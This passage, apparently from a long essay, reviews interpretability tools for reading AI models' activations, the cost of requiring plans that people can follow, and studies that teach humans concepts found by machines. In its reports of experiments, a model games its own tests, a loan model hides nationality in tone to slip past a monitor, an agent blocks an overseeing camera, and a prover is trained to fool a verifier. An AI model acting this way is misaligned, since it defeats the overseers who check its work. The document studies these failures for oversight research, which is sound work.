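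Šekrst and Geld contrast this with tests that change the internal state and observe the effect. In earlier work, Anthropic researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had not represented Texas, the test could have shown that.

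The rabbit experiment is also a test of this kind. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection, but they think the connection doesn't establish what kind of state is involved. Changing "reward" to "penalty" affected the model's choice of number, but the state could have been a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain outputs. They suggest reporting the part of a description that identifies a state separately from the part that explains it, and treating the explanation as a hypothesis until someone tests it.

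Their objection seems right about the reconstruction score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat the score as proof, and they backed up their case studies with other methods. But such checks will be harder to make when a plan depends on an undiscovered mechanism. The researchers knew from geography that replacing Texas with California should produce Sacramento. Operators who don't understand a mechanism may not know what should change when they alter the AI's representation of it.

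### How often the descriptions are wrong

In autumn 2026, Lek, Xia and colleagues measured the false claims more closely in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, using an AI judge to split each description into separate claims and compare them with the text the model had been reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text.

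The same descriptions were still informative enough that a judge who saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. In one example, the text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of a person with the stage name Jonn Hart. The description correctly conveyed that the text was giving somebody's real name, but it offered several names, all of them wrong.

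More training doesn't seem to solve the problem of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in Claude models. Lek and colleagues later trained new NLAs for three open models and found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also cite work by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, who found that NLAs with different starting points could reconstruct activations about equally well but differ in how plausible their claims were.

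*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can distinguish a true claim from a similar false one. The NLA's own reconstructor judged each description by comparing it with the real activation, which should give it an advantage over a human reader, who never sees the activation. It ranked the right description above descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when another model had changed a single claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this is barely distinguishable from guessing.

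Denamganaï assumed that the original description was true. This is doubtful, because Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from the NLA released for the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B, were unsupported or contradicted. Some of Denamganaï's comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, with no right answer. The experiment still gives operators little reason to trust the reconstructor as a fact-checker.

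### Two ways to reduce false claims

Lek and colleagues traced part of the problem to the squared error, which can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. If the reconstructor has no information and guesses "right", its squared error is 0, 4, 2 or 2, depending on the true direction, which averages 2. If the verbalizer correctly describes the activation as horizontal and the reconstructor guesses "right" again, its error is either 0 or 4, which still averages 2. The verbalizer therefore gets no credit for ruling out half the possibilities.

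Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation. The reconstructor must then remove the noise. If the noisy copy seems to point somewhere between up and right, it now helps to know that the original was horizontal. The table compares this method with standard training. Accuracy is how often a judge who saw only the description correctly answered questions about the text, such as its topic or tense.

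| Language model | False or unsupported claims, standard | False or unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The improvement cost little or no accuracy, but most of the claims were still false or unsupported.

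Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly, using an AI judge that read the text, raised the verbalizer's reward for verifiably true claims and lowered it for verifiably false ones. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For example, it described an announcement about a Korean language event as an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". Adding the reward only for a short period at the end of training made the claims substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

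This method depends on claims that the judge can check. The judge was instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, because the text couldn't confirm or refute them. Claims about how an undiscovered mechanism works would often be uncheckable for the same reason. Training might make the verbalizer more truthful in general, but it would not directly reward or penalize the claims that operators most need to be true.

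Bazzani and Mossing also asked the language model Qwen3-8B to work out a writer's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of the questions, it did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. The descriptions therefore brought out information that the model had picked up but couldn't report when asked. With long training, however, the descriptions got worse at revealing some information, including the historical period and the methods the model used on maths problems, even as reconstruction improved.

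### Reading single words with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that avoids invented sentences by producing only a ranked list of words. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later.

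The researchers start by making a tiny change to an activation at one layer and working out how this would change the activations at the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. A table of numbers called a Jacobian records these effects. They average the Jacobians over many positions in 1,000 prompts, so that the result reflects what an activation generally leads the model to say and depends less on any one context:

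J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

To read a new activation h, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual procedure for turning a final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. In one test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", although none of these words appeared in the output.

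The directions behind these words also affect what the model says. When the model was about to name a sport it had thought of, the lens showed "Soccer". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the model answered "Rugby" after the researchers replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby".

At any moment, only about 25 of these word directions are meaningfully active, and together they account for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Most of the features the researchers identified in the model lay outside this part of the activations, yet this part had most of the influence on what the model could report. The researchers split the model's representations of concepts into a part made up of word directions, which held 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the word-direction part for another concept's put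 the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

This result also shows why a high FVE can be misleading. A reconstruction could recover more than 90% of the variance in a concept's representation and still miss nearly everything that lets the model talk about the concept.

Most features lie outside, but these are mostly concerned with syntax and bookkeeping, which operators can usually ignore. The finding therefore doesn't mean that the model is full of scientific ideas it can't express. But the model can also use a familiar concept when its name is missing from the readout, so operators can't conclude from a missing word that the model isn't using the concept. When the researchers asked the model to continue a passage set in the past, it chose words in the right tense, but "past" did not appear in the readout. The word did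 appear when they asked when the events took place.

Some kinds of thinking are easier to see through the lens than others. When the researchers removed the most active word directions, the model lost almost all ability to solve problems that required several steps of silent reasoning, but it could still judge whether a text was positive or negative. The researchers warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might also bypass the part that the lens can read. An unfamiliar plan that the AI has to reason out might leave more traces than one it has learned to carry out automatically.

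### A concept with no human name

The concepts in these tests already had human names, because the researchers needed to know what a correct reading would look like. The tests therefore can't show directly what would happen with a concept that people lack, but the way the tools work gives some idea.

The Jacobian lens can show only tokens from the model's vocabulary, so a concept with no name might appear as a scatter of related words. For example, after the model read "shark" at the start of a list, the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "submarine". If someone could use such a lens, limited to tenth-century words, on an air conditioner engineer's thoughts, it might show "squeeze", "wind" and "cold". The reader would learn roughly what the engineer was thinking about, but not how pressure relates to temperature, because the lens doesn't show how the words fit together.

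Sometimes the researchers couldn't make sense of the top words. They don't know whether these readouts were noise, concepts with no single-token name, or meaningful content they had failed to recognise. An operator who saw an unreadable list while an AI was planning would have the same difficulty.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of reading to phrases. The method computes a direction from the text of a candidate phrase and measures how well the activation matches it. This might help with a concept such as "prompt injection", which the Jacobian lens shows as separate words. But the method needs a phrase to test, so it doesn't name concepts that nobody has described.

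An NLA has more room to describe a concept that has no name, as someone without the word "house" could describe a building where people live. Training would reward such a description if it helped the reconstructor recover the activation. But a familiar concept that is nearly right might score almost as well, and both the warm start and the penalty favour familiar language. If the verbalizer invented a word, operators would still have to learn what it meant.

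One of Anthropic's audits suggests that an NLA can at least reveal ideas that its own training text doesn't cover. The researchers studied a model trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which described biases in the systems that score an AI's answers during training. The NLA's training text contained none of these documents, but its descriptions sometimes named the study. The NLA began as a copy of the model trained on the documents, which probably explains why it could name the study. This is encouraging for cases where a model has knowledge that its operators lack, although this model had learned the idea from English text and already had words for it. An NLA that read a later layer didn't reveal the underlying idea.

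Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable". For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to state the trigger even when other tools can detect it. They haven't found this to be a barrier in their audits so far, but they don't know how much it limits the method.

Operators could treat an unusually poor reconstruction as a sign that a description had missed something important. They wouldn't learn what was missing, and an odd topic or rare wording might also cause a poor reconstruction. A good reconstruction wouldn't show that a plan was safe, because the score is an average over everything in the activation. Both tools are also built for language models. A program like AlphaZero, which learned chess without language, has no vocabulary for the lens to use and can't serve as its own verbalizer.

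The computation required also limits how much of an AI's thinking operators could read this way. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. They see NLAs as a complement to other methods, especially useful for suggesting hypotheses during an audit, and advise scepticism about individual factual claims in the descriptions.

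## The cost of allowing only plans that people can follow

Operators who can't reliably read an AI's thinking could insist on plans stated in terms they can follow and check. They would then reject any plan that depends on a mechanism people haven't discovered, and lose whatever it would have achieved. For example, a tenth-century household that accepted only cooling methods it understood would have avoided refrigerant leaks but gone without air conditioning.

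Operators and developers can impose the limit in three places:

- the parts a plan may use: the AI builds its plans only from concepts and mechanisms that people already have;
- the plans that training rewards: training reinforces a step only if an overseer, the person or system that judges the AI's actions, expects in advance that it will help;
- the explanation that must accompany a plan: the AI may find the plan however it likes, but it has to justify the plan in a form that people can check.

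Limiting the parts a plan can use excludes the most plans. Requiring the AI to explain its plan excludes the fewest, but the AI might meet this requirement without making the plan any safer.

### When a legible plan is the better choice

The cost of legibility is the value of the best plan overall minus the value of the best legible plan. Suppose the most promising plan is opaque. It is worth 100 if all goes well, but it has a hidden chance p of producing a loss of 400 instead. The best legible plan is worth 70 and, for simplicity, has no hidden risk. The expected value of the opaque plan is:

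100(1 − p) − 400p = 100 − 500p

The illegible plan's expected value falls below the legible plan's 70 once p exceeds 30/500, or 6%. Requiring a legible plan therefore loses 30 in expected value if p is zero and 15 if p is 3%. Above 6% it loses nothing, because the legible plan is then the best one available. Operators who compared only the promised results would put the loss at 30 whatever the value of p.

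Operators usually can't estimate p, because it depends on the mechanisms and side effects they don't understand. A track record would help. If p were 6%, a run of 49 similar plans would have slightly less than a 5% chance of avoiding disaster, so 49 successes would be fairly good evidence that p is lower. But a plan with no precedent has no such record, and recent successes are weak evidence about harm that takes ten years to appear.

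The break-even point also depends on how bad the disaster is. If the possible loss is 40,000, the legible plan is better once p exceeds about 0.07%, and operators would need about 4,000 successes to reach the same confidence. This is why people who worry about irreversible disasters are willing to give up so much performance for legibility.

Legible plans can fail too, as the elixir did in 1937 even though everyone at the drug company could follow its recipe. If the legible plan has a 2% chance of the same loss of 400, its expected value drops to 60.6, and the opaque plan's is higher until p reaches 7.9%. Being able to follow a plan is valuable only to the extent that it helps operators find its flaws.

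### Predicting through named concepts

Nobody has measured what is lost by requiring legibility in plans that rely on undiscovered science, but researchers have measured it for simpler tasks. A concept bottleneck model, for example, must make its predictions through concepts that people have named. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents such models for grading arthritis in knee x-rays and identifying birds in photographs. One part of the model, g, turns an image x into a score for each concept, such as "bone spur" or "black wing". Another part, f, makes the prediction from those scores alone, f(g(x)). A radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that score and see how the grade changes.

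The x-ray model used 10 clinical concepts, and the bird model used 112 attributes to tell 200 species apart. Koh and colleagues compared them with standard models that had no bottleneck:

| Model | Birds misidentified | Error in x-ray grade |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Bottleneck, both parts trained together | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, parts trained separately | 24.0% | 0.435 |

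The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, probably because radiologists use those same concepts to assign the grade. Bird species differ in many ways that the 112 attributes don't cover, so a model limited to those attributes had less information. Training both parts together recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model adjust its concept scores to suit the final prediction, but this also made it easier for the scores to stop matching what their names mean.

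### Leakage

Leakage happens when a concept score carries information that doesn't belong to the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that got better at recognising men by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Someone reading that score would think it was only about age.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, looked for leakage in models trained on the same bird photographs. To find out how much the concepts could explain, they first gave classifiers only the attributes that human annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas reported accuracies for bottleneck models are commonly above 70%.

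Much of the difference came from parts of the picture unrelated to the named concept. Saralajew and colleagues measured how well they could predict the species from a model's concept scores alone. They got 72% right with a network that could use the whole image, but only 43% when each score had to come from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The lower figure is close to what the annotators' own labels support.

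For many concepts on the body, wings and tail, even the small-patch model used the bird's head instead of the relevant part. It could do this because, in the usual version of the training data, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, whether or not the relevant part is visible. A model can therefore get "red wing" right by recognising the species from its head.

A popular variant, the concept embedding model, bases its prediction on a longer list of numbers for each concept but shows people only a single score. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept referred to. The concept's score fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so anyone monitoring the scores would have had little idea why the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases.

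These results suggest that the 2.4 percentage points in the table greatly understate how much worse a model would perform if it relied on the 112 attributes alone. The true figure is uncertain, because a single annotator labelled each photograph and made mistakes, and a model may detect differences that a yes-or-no label can't record. For these reasons, Saralajew and colleagues treat 37% as a rough reference point.

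Leakage isn't always bad. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that a model can become much less accurate when it can use only its named concepts. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage may be harmless if the list of concepts is incomplete, but they think researchers should find the source of the extra accuracy before attributing it to the concepts.

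An operator's list of approved concepts will normally be incomplete. If the best plan depends on a mechanism that nobody has named, training that rewards results will push the AI to encode the missing information under names already on the list. The plan would then appear to use only approved concepts.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models that people can understand from the start, instead of building opaque models and explaining them afterwards. Rudin also denies that this generally means giving up accuracy, especially when the data consist of meaningful features, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and past illnesses.

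For data of this kind, the evidence mostly supports Rudin. One interpretable design is the generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

prediction = f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + …

A doctor can draw each feature's contribution as a curve and see how the predicted risk changes with age. Some versions add terms for pairs of features, which people can still plot. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a model of this type on a large benchmark of tabular data (data in rows and columns), where it ranked in the top third of about 30 methods. The paper also found that the additive structure had an advantage when the test data differed from the training data. This is encouraging because operators considering a new plan will often face conditions they don't know.

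*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque combinations of models were slightly more accurate than decision trees and lists of rules. Interpretable methods may also need more computing time. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, and the methods that searched for the simplest possible structure took much longer to train. They didn't include opaque models, so their results don't show how much accuracy the interpretable ones gave up.

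The claim is weaker where the answer depends on many features at once. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that additive models lose performance on such data, though they remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. One or two pixels of a photograph reveal almost nothing about a bird's species. The useful features are patterns that a person or a network has to find first. Rudin gives an example from computer vision, but the bird models suggest that keeping both the accuracy and the meaning of the concepts is harder there.

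Rudin's argument applies best when people have already identified and recorded the features that matter. A hospital choosing between familiar treatments may be in that position. If a treatment works through an undiscovered process, the patients' records have no column for it, and a simple model fitted to the other columns can't make up for that.

### Rewarding only steps that an overseer endorses

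Developers can also leave the AI's concepts alone and change which plans it learns to carry out. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that lead to high reward. An action normally gets credit for everything that follows:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the immediate reward, r₂ and r₃ are later rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. An AI trained this way can learn a long strategy because it worked, even if nobody understands why. If the strategy worked by fooling whoever gives the reward, training reinforces that too.

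In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose removing the later rewards. Each action earns only its immediate reward, r₁, plus an approval score, a₁. The overseer sets this score by estimating how useful the action will be later, without seeing what actually happens. The AI can still learn plans with many steps, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer beforehand.

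Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small settings. In one, a language model wrote tests and then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs scored well on those but badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model got less reward during training but wrote better programs.

In another experiment, a language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten version. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern. A monitor that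 checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. With MONA, the model did about as well as a model can without using nationality.

The last setting was a simple grid on which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game after the first box, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in. Using the original project's data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that a neural network did this 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA and a perfect overseer.

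In the programming test, ordinary training seemed to produce a better system because the measurements didn't include the harm. The apparent disadvantage of legibility was therefore misleading in the same way as the claimed value of 100 in the worked example.

Allowing only plans that people can follow can also rule out good ones. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for MONA to produce a move like AlphaGo's move 37, because human experts didn't see that move's value in advance. For this reason, they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they expected developers to be able to detect and fix. They designed it for much more capable systems.

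The cost depends heavily on how the overseer decides what to approve. The strictest overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. A more lenient one could approve anything they expect to be useful to the AI, since people can often judge a plan they couldn't carry out. The overseer could also consult a research team or a prediction market, which would let the AI use ideas that the overseer alone wouldn't understand. But traders in a market might notice an applicant's nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning how the AI would get it.

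At the other extreme, the overseer waits to see the results, and MONA becomes ordinary training again. Farquhar and colleagues tested a step in this direction with the loan applications. They based approval on a fixed copy of the model's decision after it read each summary, and the summaries soon began to convey nationality again.

In practice, a trained model would probably have to do much of the approving. Heath tried this on the grid and saw no agent block the camera, but the best agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under a perfect overseer. Heath had trained it for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, and thinks it had mostly not learned the task yet. The result therefore doesn't show how much an imperfect overseer would reduce performance.

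MONA also doesn't help when a single step is dangerous by itself. If an operator approves a whole blueprint at once, or one release of an unfamiliar protein, there are no later steps to separate from it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough to evaluate accurately, but isolating an unfamiliar step doesn't show what it will do, as with Soares's strand of DNA.

### Requiring an explanation that people can check

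If operators require only a good explanation, the AI may use any plan it can justify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied an early version of this idea in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using GPT-4 family models and grade-school maths problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answers. Its solutions became longer and stranger, and eventually almost unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people who had 45 seconds to check each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they had with the model's earlier solutions.

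Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models against each other. A large "prover" wrote solutions, and a small "verifier" judged whether they were correct. They rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, in half of the cases with a correct solution and in the other half with an incorrect one. After each round, they trained a new verifier on the tricks that had fooled the previous one. Over several rounds, people also got better at judging the solutions the prover wrote when it was rewarded for correct ones, although the training had used only the verifier's judgments.

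The prover's final accuracy was about 60%, compared with about 80% for the model trained only on right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a "legibility tax". They acknowledge that they may have overestimated it, because the prover had to use the same text both to work out the answer and to justify it.

The gap between prover and verifier also mattered. The method worked when the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. With equal power, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause. But if a verifier really can be too weak, the same may be true of human operators, who won't become more capable as AI does.

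Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, largely avoided the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem in whatever way works best, and the other rewrites the solution for the verifier while keeping the answer. Their models were much smaller than OpenAI's. The solver got 57.0% of the answers right and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained in roughly the original way. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

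OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested how well a second model could detect behavior such as cheating by reading a language model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. Across 24 test environments, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Developers who chose the smaller model would accept a "monitorability tax" of extra computation and slightly lower ability. OpenAI trained each model only once, so the size of the tax is uncertain. Detecting that a model is cheating is also much easier than judging whether an unfamiliar plan will work.

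### Legible parts or a readable story

Operators can follow everything that makes a plan work if it is made of parts they can understand. When an opaque plan comes with a readable explanation, they can follow the explanation, but the plan may also work in ways that the explanation omits.

For a maths problem, an explanation written afterwards may be enough. If the rewritten solution is a valid proof, the answer is right however the solver found it, and the same is true of a machine-checked proof. With a plan, the side effects matter as well as the result, and a correct explanation can omit them. Kim and Lee's result therefore shows that producing a readable account can require little sacrifice, but not that producing a legible plan would.

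Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measure two properties of a model's written reasoning. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. A clear explanation could still omit an important step. Several leading models of 2025 did well on both measures, but Emmons and colleagues warn that their method doesn't replace tests against a deliberately evasive model.

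Concept bottlenecks offer an extreme example of an explanation that has no effect on the model's answer. Researchers can measure leakage by comparing how much a predicted concept reveals about the final answer with how much its true value reveals. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied this measure to four designs. One scored almost zero, but only because it predicted the answer directly from the image instead of using its concepts.

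Operators could check for this by asking engineers who haven't seen the plan to rebuild it from the explanation alone. Suppose an AI explains that its car-painting machines stop copying themselves when a counter reaches zero. The engineers could design a machine with only that counter and the other parts described in the explanation, then test a few in a sealed room. If their version fails, the explanation is missing something the original needs. If it works but paints more slowly, the operators can use it instead, and the difference in speed is what they give up to have a plan people can follow.

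## Teaching people the concepts a machine has found

Instead of limiting an AI to plans its operators can already follow, developers could teach the operators the concepts its plans use. A tenth-century reader who had learned how pressure affects temperature would understand much more of an air conditioner's blueprint. With an AI, somebody first has to find the unfamiliar concept inside the system, and then people have to be able to learn it. Schut and colleagues tried to find such concepts in the chess program AlphaZero and teach them to four of the strongest players in the world.

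### Finding concepts that nobody has named

AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play it preferred with a worse line from the same position. They reasoned that if AlphaZero had a plan, some concept should be more strongly present along the preferred line.

They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, with one entry for each entry in the network's activations at a particular layer. If z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of the worse one, the task is to:

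minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

The product v·z measures how strongly a position shows the concept. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant material. A list of zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so a working version has to rule that out. The inequality reverses when a plan avoids something, such as losing a piece. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them might be arbitrary.

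To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, with Elo ratings 75 points apart, disagreed about the best move. This still left many candidate ideas that were already familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers added two filters.

The first filter kept only concepts that another AI could learn, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. Schut and colleagues trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. It learned faster from the concept's examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

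The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and human games through the same network and extracted from each a set of basis vectors, patterns that can be added together in different amounts to rebuild other patterns. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns rebuilt it more accurately than the human ones, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, and fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both filters.

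The novelty filter compares games rather than players' knowledge, so it could treat an idea as new when a grandmaster already understands it but it rarely comes up in play. The grandmasters did describe moves as "something new" and "not natural", which is some independent evidence of novelty.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, the natural choice. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first. Black attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. It ends up on the square the grandmaster chose, but the pawn's advance has weakened the defences around Black's king. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. If the pawn had not moved to h6, the same sacrifice would lose the game.

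Chess players already know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but the combination was new to them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't immediately clear what this puzzle has in common with another puzzle for the same concept, so they were teaching a concept they couldn't fully describe.

### What the grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles again with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the first set twice.

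| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

These figures come from the 2025 journal version. The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The journal version still lists that player's improvement as 6 percentage points, although its counts give an improvement of 9. Altogether, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

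Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. Any set of whole-number changes that fits the reported counts has a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, compared with 7 on the published figures. This is still some evidence of learning, but much weaker than the published figures suggest.

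The researchers used different puzzles before and after the lesson so that players couldn't answer from memory. They divided the puzzles at random, but with only four per concept in each set, one set could easily have been harder than the other.

After seeing a dozen strange moves, the grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. Comparing them with a second group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games could have tested this. The researchers made this comparison with the AI students, but the main paper doesn't describe one with people.

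The study also can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded those that the AI student didn't learn. They chose world champions because such players were the most likely to be able to learn the new ideas. Schut and colleagues call the result "a proof of concept", which seems fair. The result makes it more plausible that people can learn from a machine's internal states, but we can't infer much from it about how often a given operator would succeed.

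### An experiment with an untaught group

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on a much simpler task. It paid 1,155 people to find high-scoring routes through networks of nodes, where each link raised or lowered the player's score. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each, but most people avoided the losses.

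The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, the first generation included three computer players that had discovered the best strategy. Later generations were all human. Each person chose a player from the previous generation to watch, knowing that player's score but not whether it was a machine.

In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In 9 of the 15 populations that started with machines, some people in every later generation used it, while the other six populations learned it and then lost it. In each later generation of these 15 populations, about 30% to 50% of people wrote that they were deliberately accepting losses, so many could state the strategy as well as use it.

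The comparison shows that people learned something from the machines that they would rarely have found alone. But the strategy, accepting some losses now to win more later, is easy to understand, and the players already had every concept they needed to describe it. The chess study dealt with more difficult ideas but had a weaker design, and neither study tested an undiscovered scientific mechanism.

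In both experiments, people learned mostly by watching good moves. An AI could also explain itself in writing. The computer scientist Donald Michie used the term "ultra-strong" for machine learning that passes on what it has learned in a form people can use. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a demanding test of this. Scientists taught by an AI must be able to solve problems or design experiments that they couldn't before.

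*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared people who learned by themselves with people who received explanations from a language model or short ones from experts. Participants practised on electrical circuits and then faced problems with a similar structure in two other fields. The paper concludes that the machine-written explanations "do not yet suffice" to teach the strategy. Language models have improved a lot since then, so newer ones might do better.

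### Coining words for machine concepts

Chess players can learn from puzzles because puzzles are plentiful and have checkable answers. In other fields, people may need to discuss a concept before they can learn it. Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose coining new words (neologisms) for concepts that existing vocabulary doesn't name. They think a new word would also remind researchers that a machine's concept may differ from the human one it resembles. For instance, if researchers find a part of a network that responds to happy and sad text, calling it "sentiment" could lead them to assume it works like human sentiment.

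They also showed how to add such a word to a language model. A model represents each word or part of a word by a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a new word, w, put it into ordinary sentences and adjust only its embedding, E_w:

minimise over E_w the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

Here x is a prompt that contains the new word, y_c is a response that fits the word's intended meaning, and y_r is one that doesn't. The loss L falls as the model favours y_c more strongly over y_r. Every other number in the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before on prompts without the new word.

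One of their new words replaced "ensure" in prompts that asked for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Google's Gemma model met none of these length requirements when the prompts used "ensure", but met them much more often when they used the new word.

The researchers used another new word to ask for variety. They had Gemma repeatedly guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 tries its expected chance of finding the number was only about 20%. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

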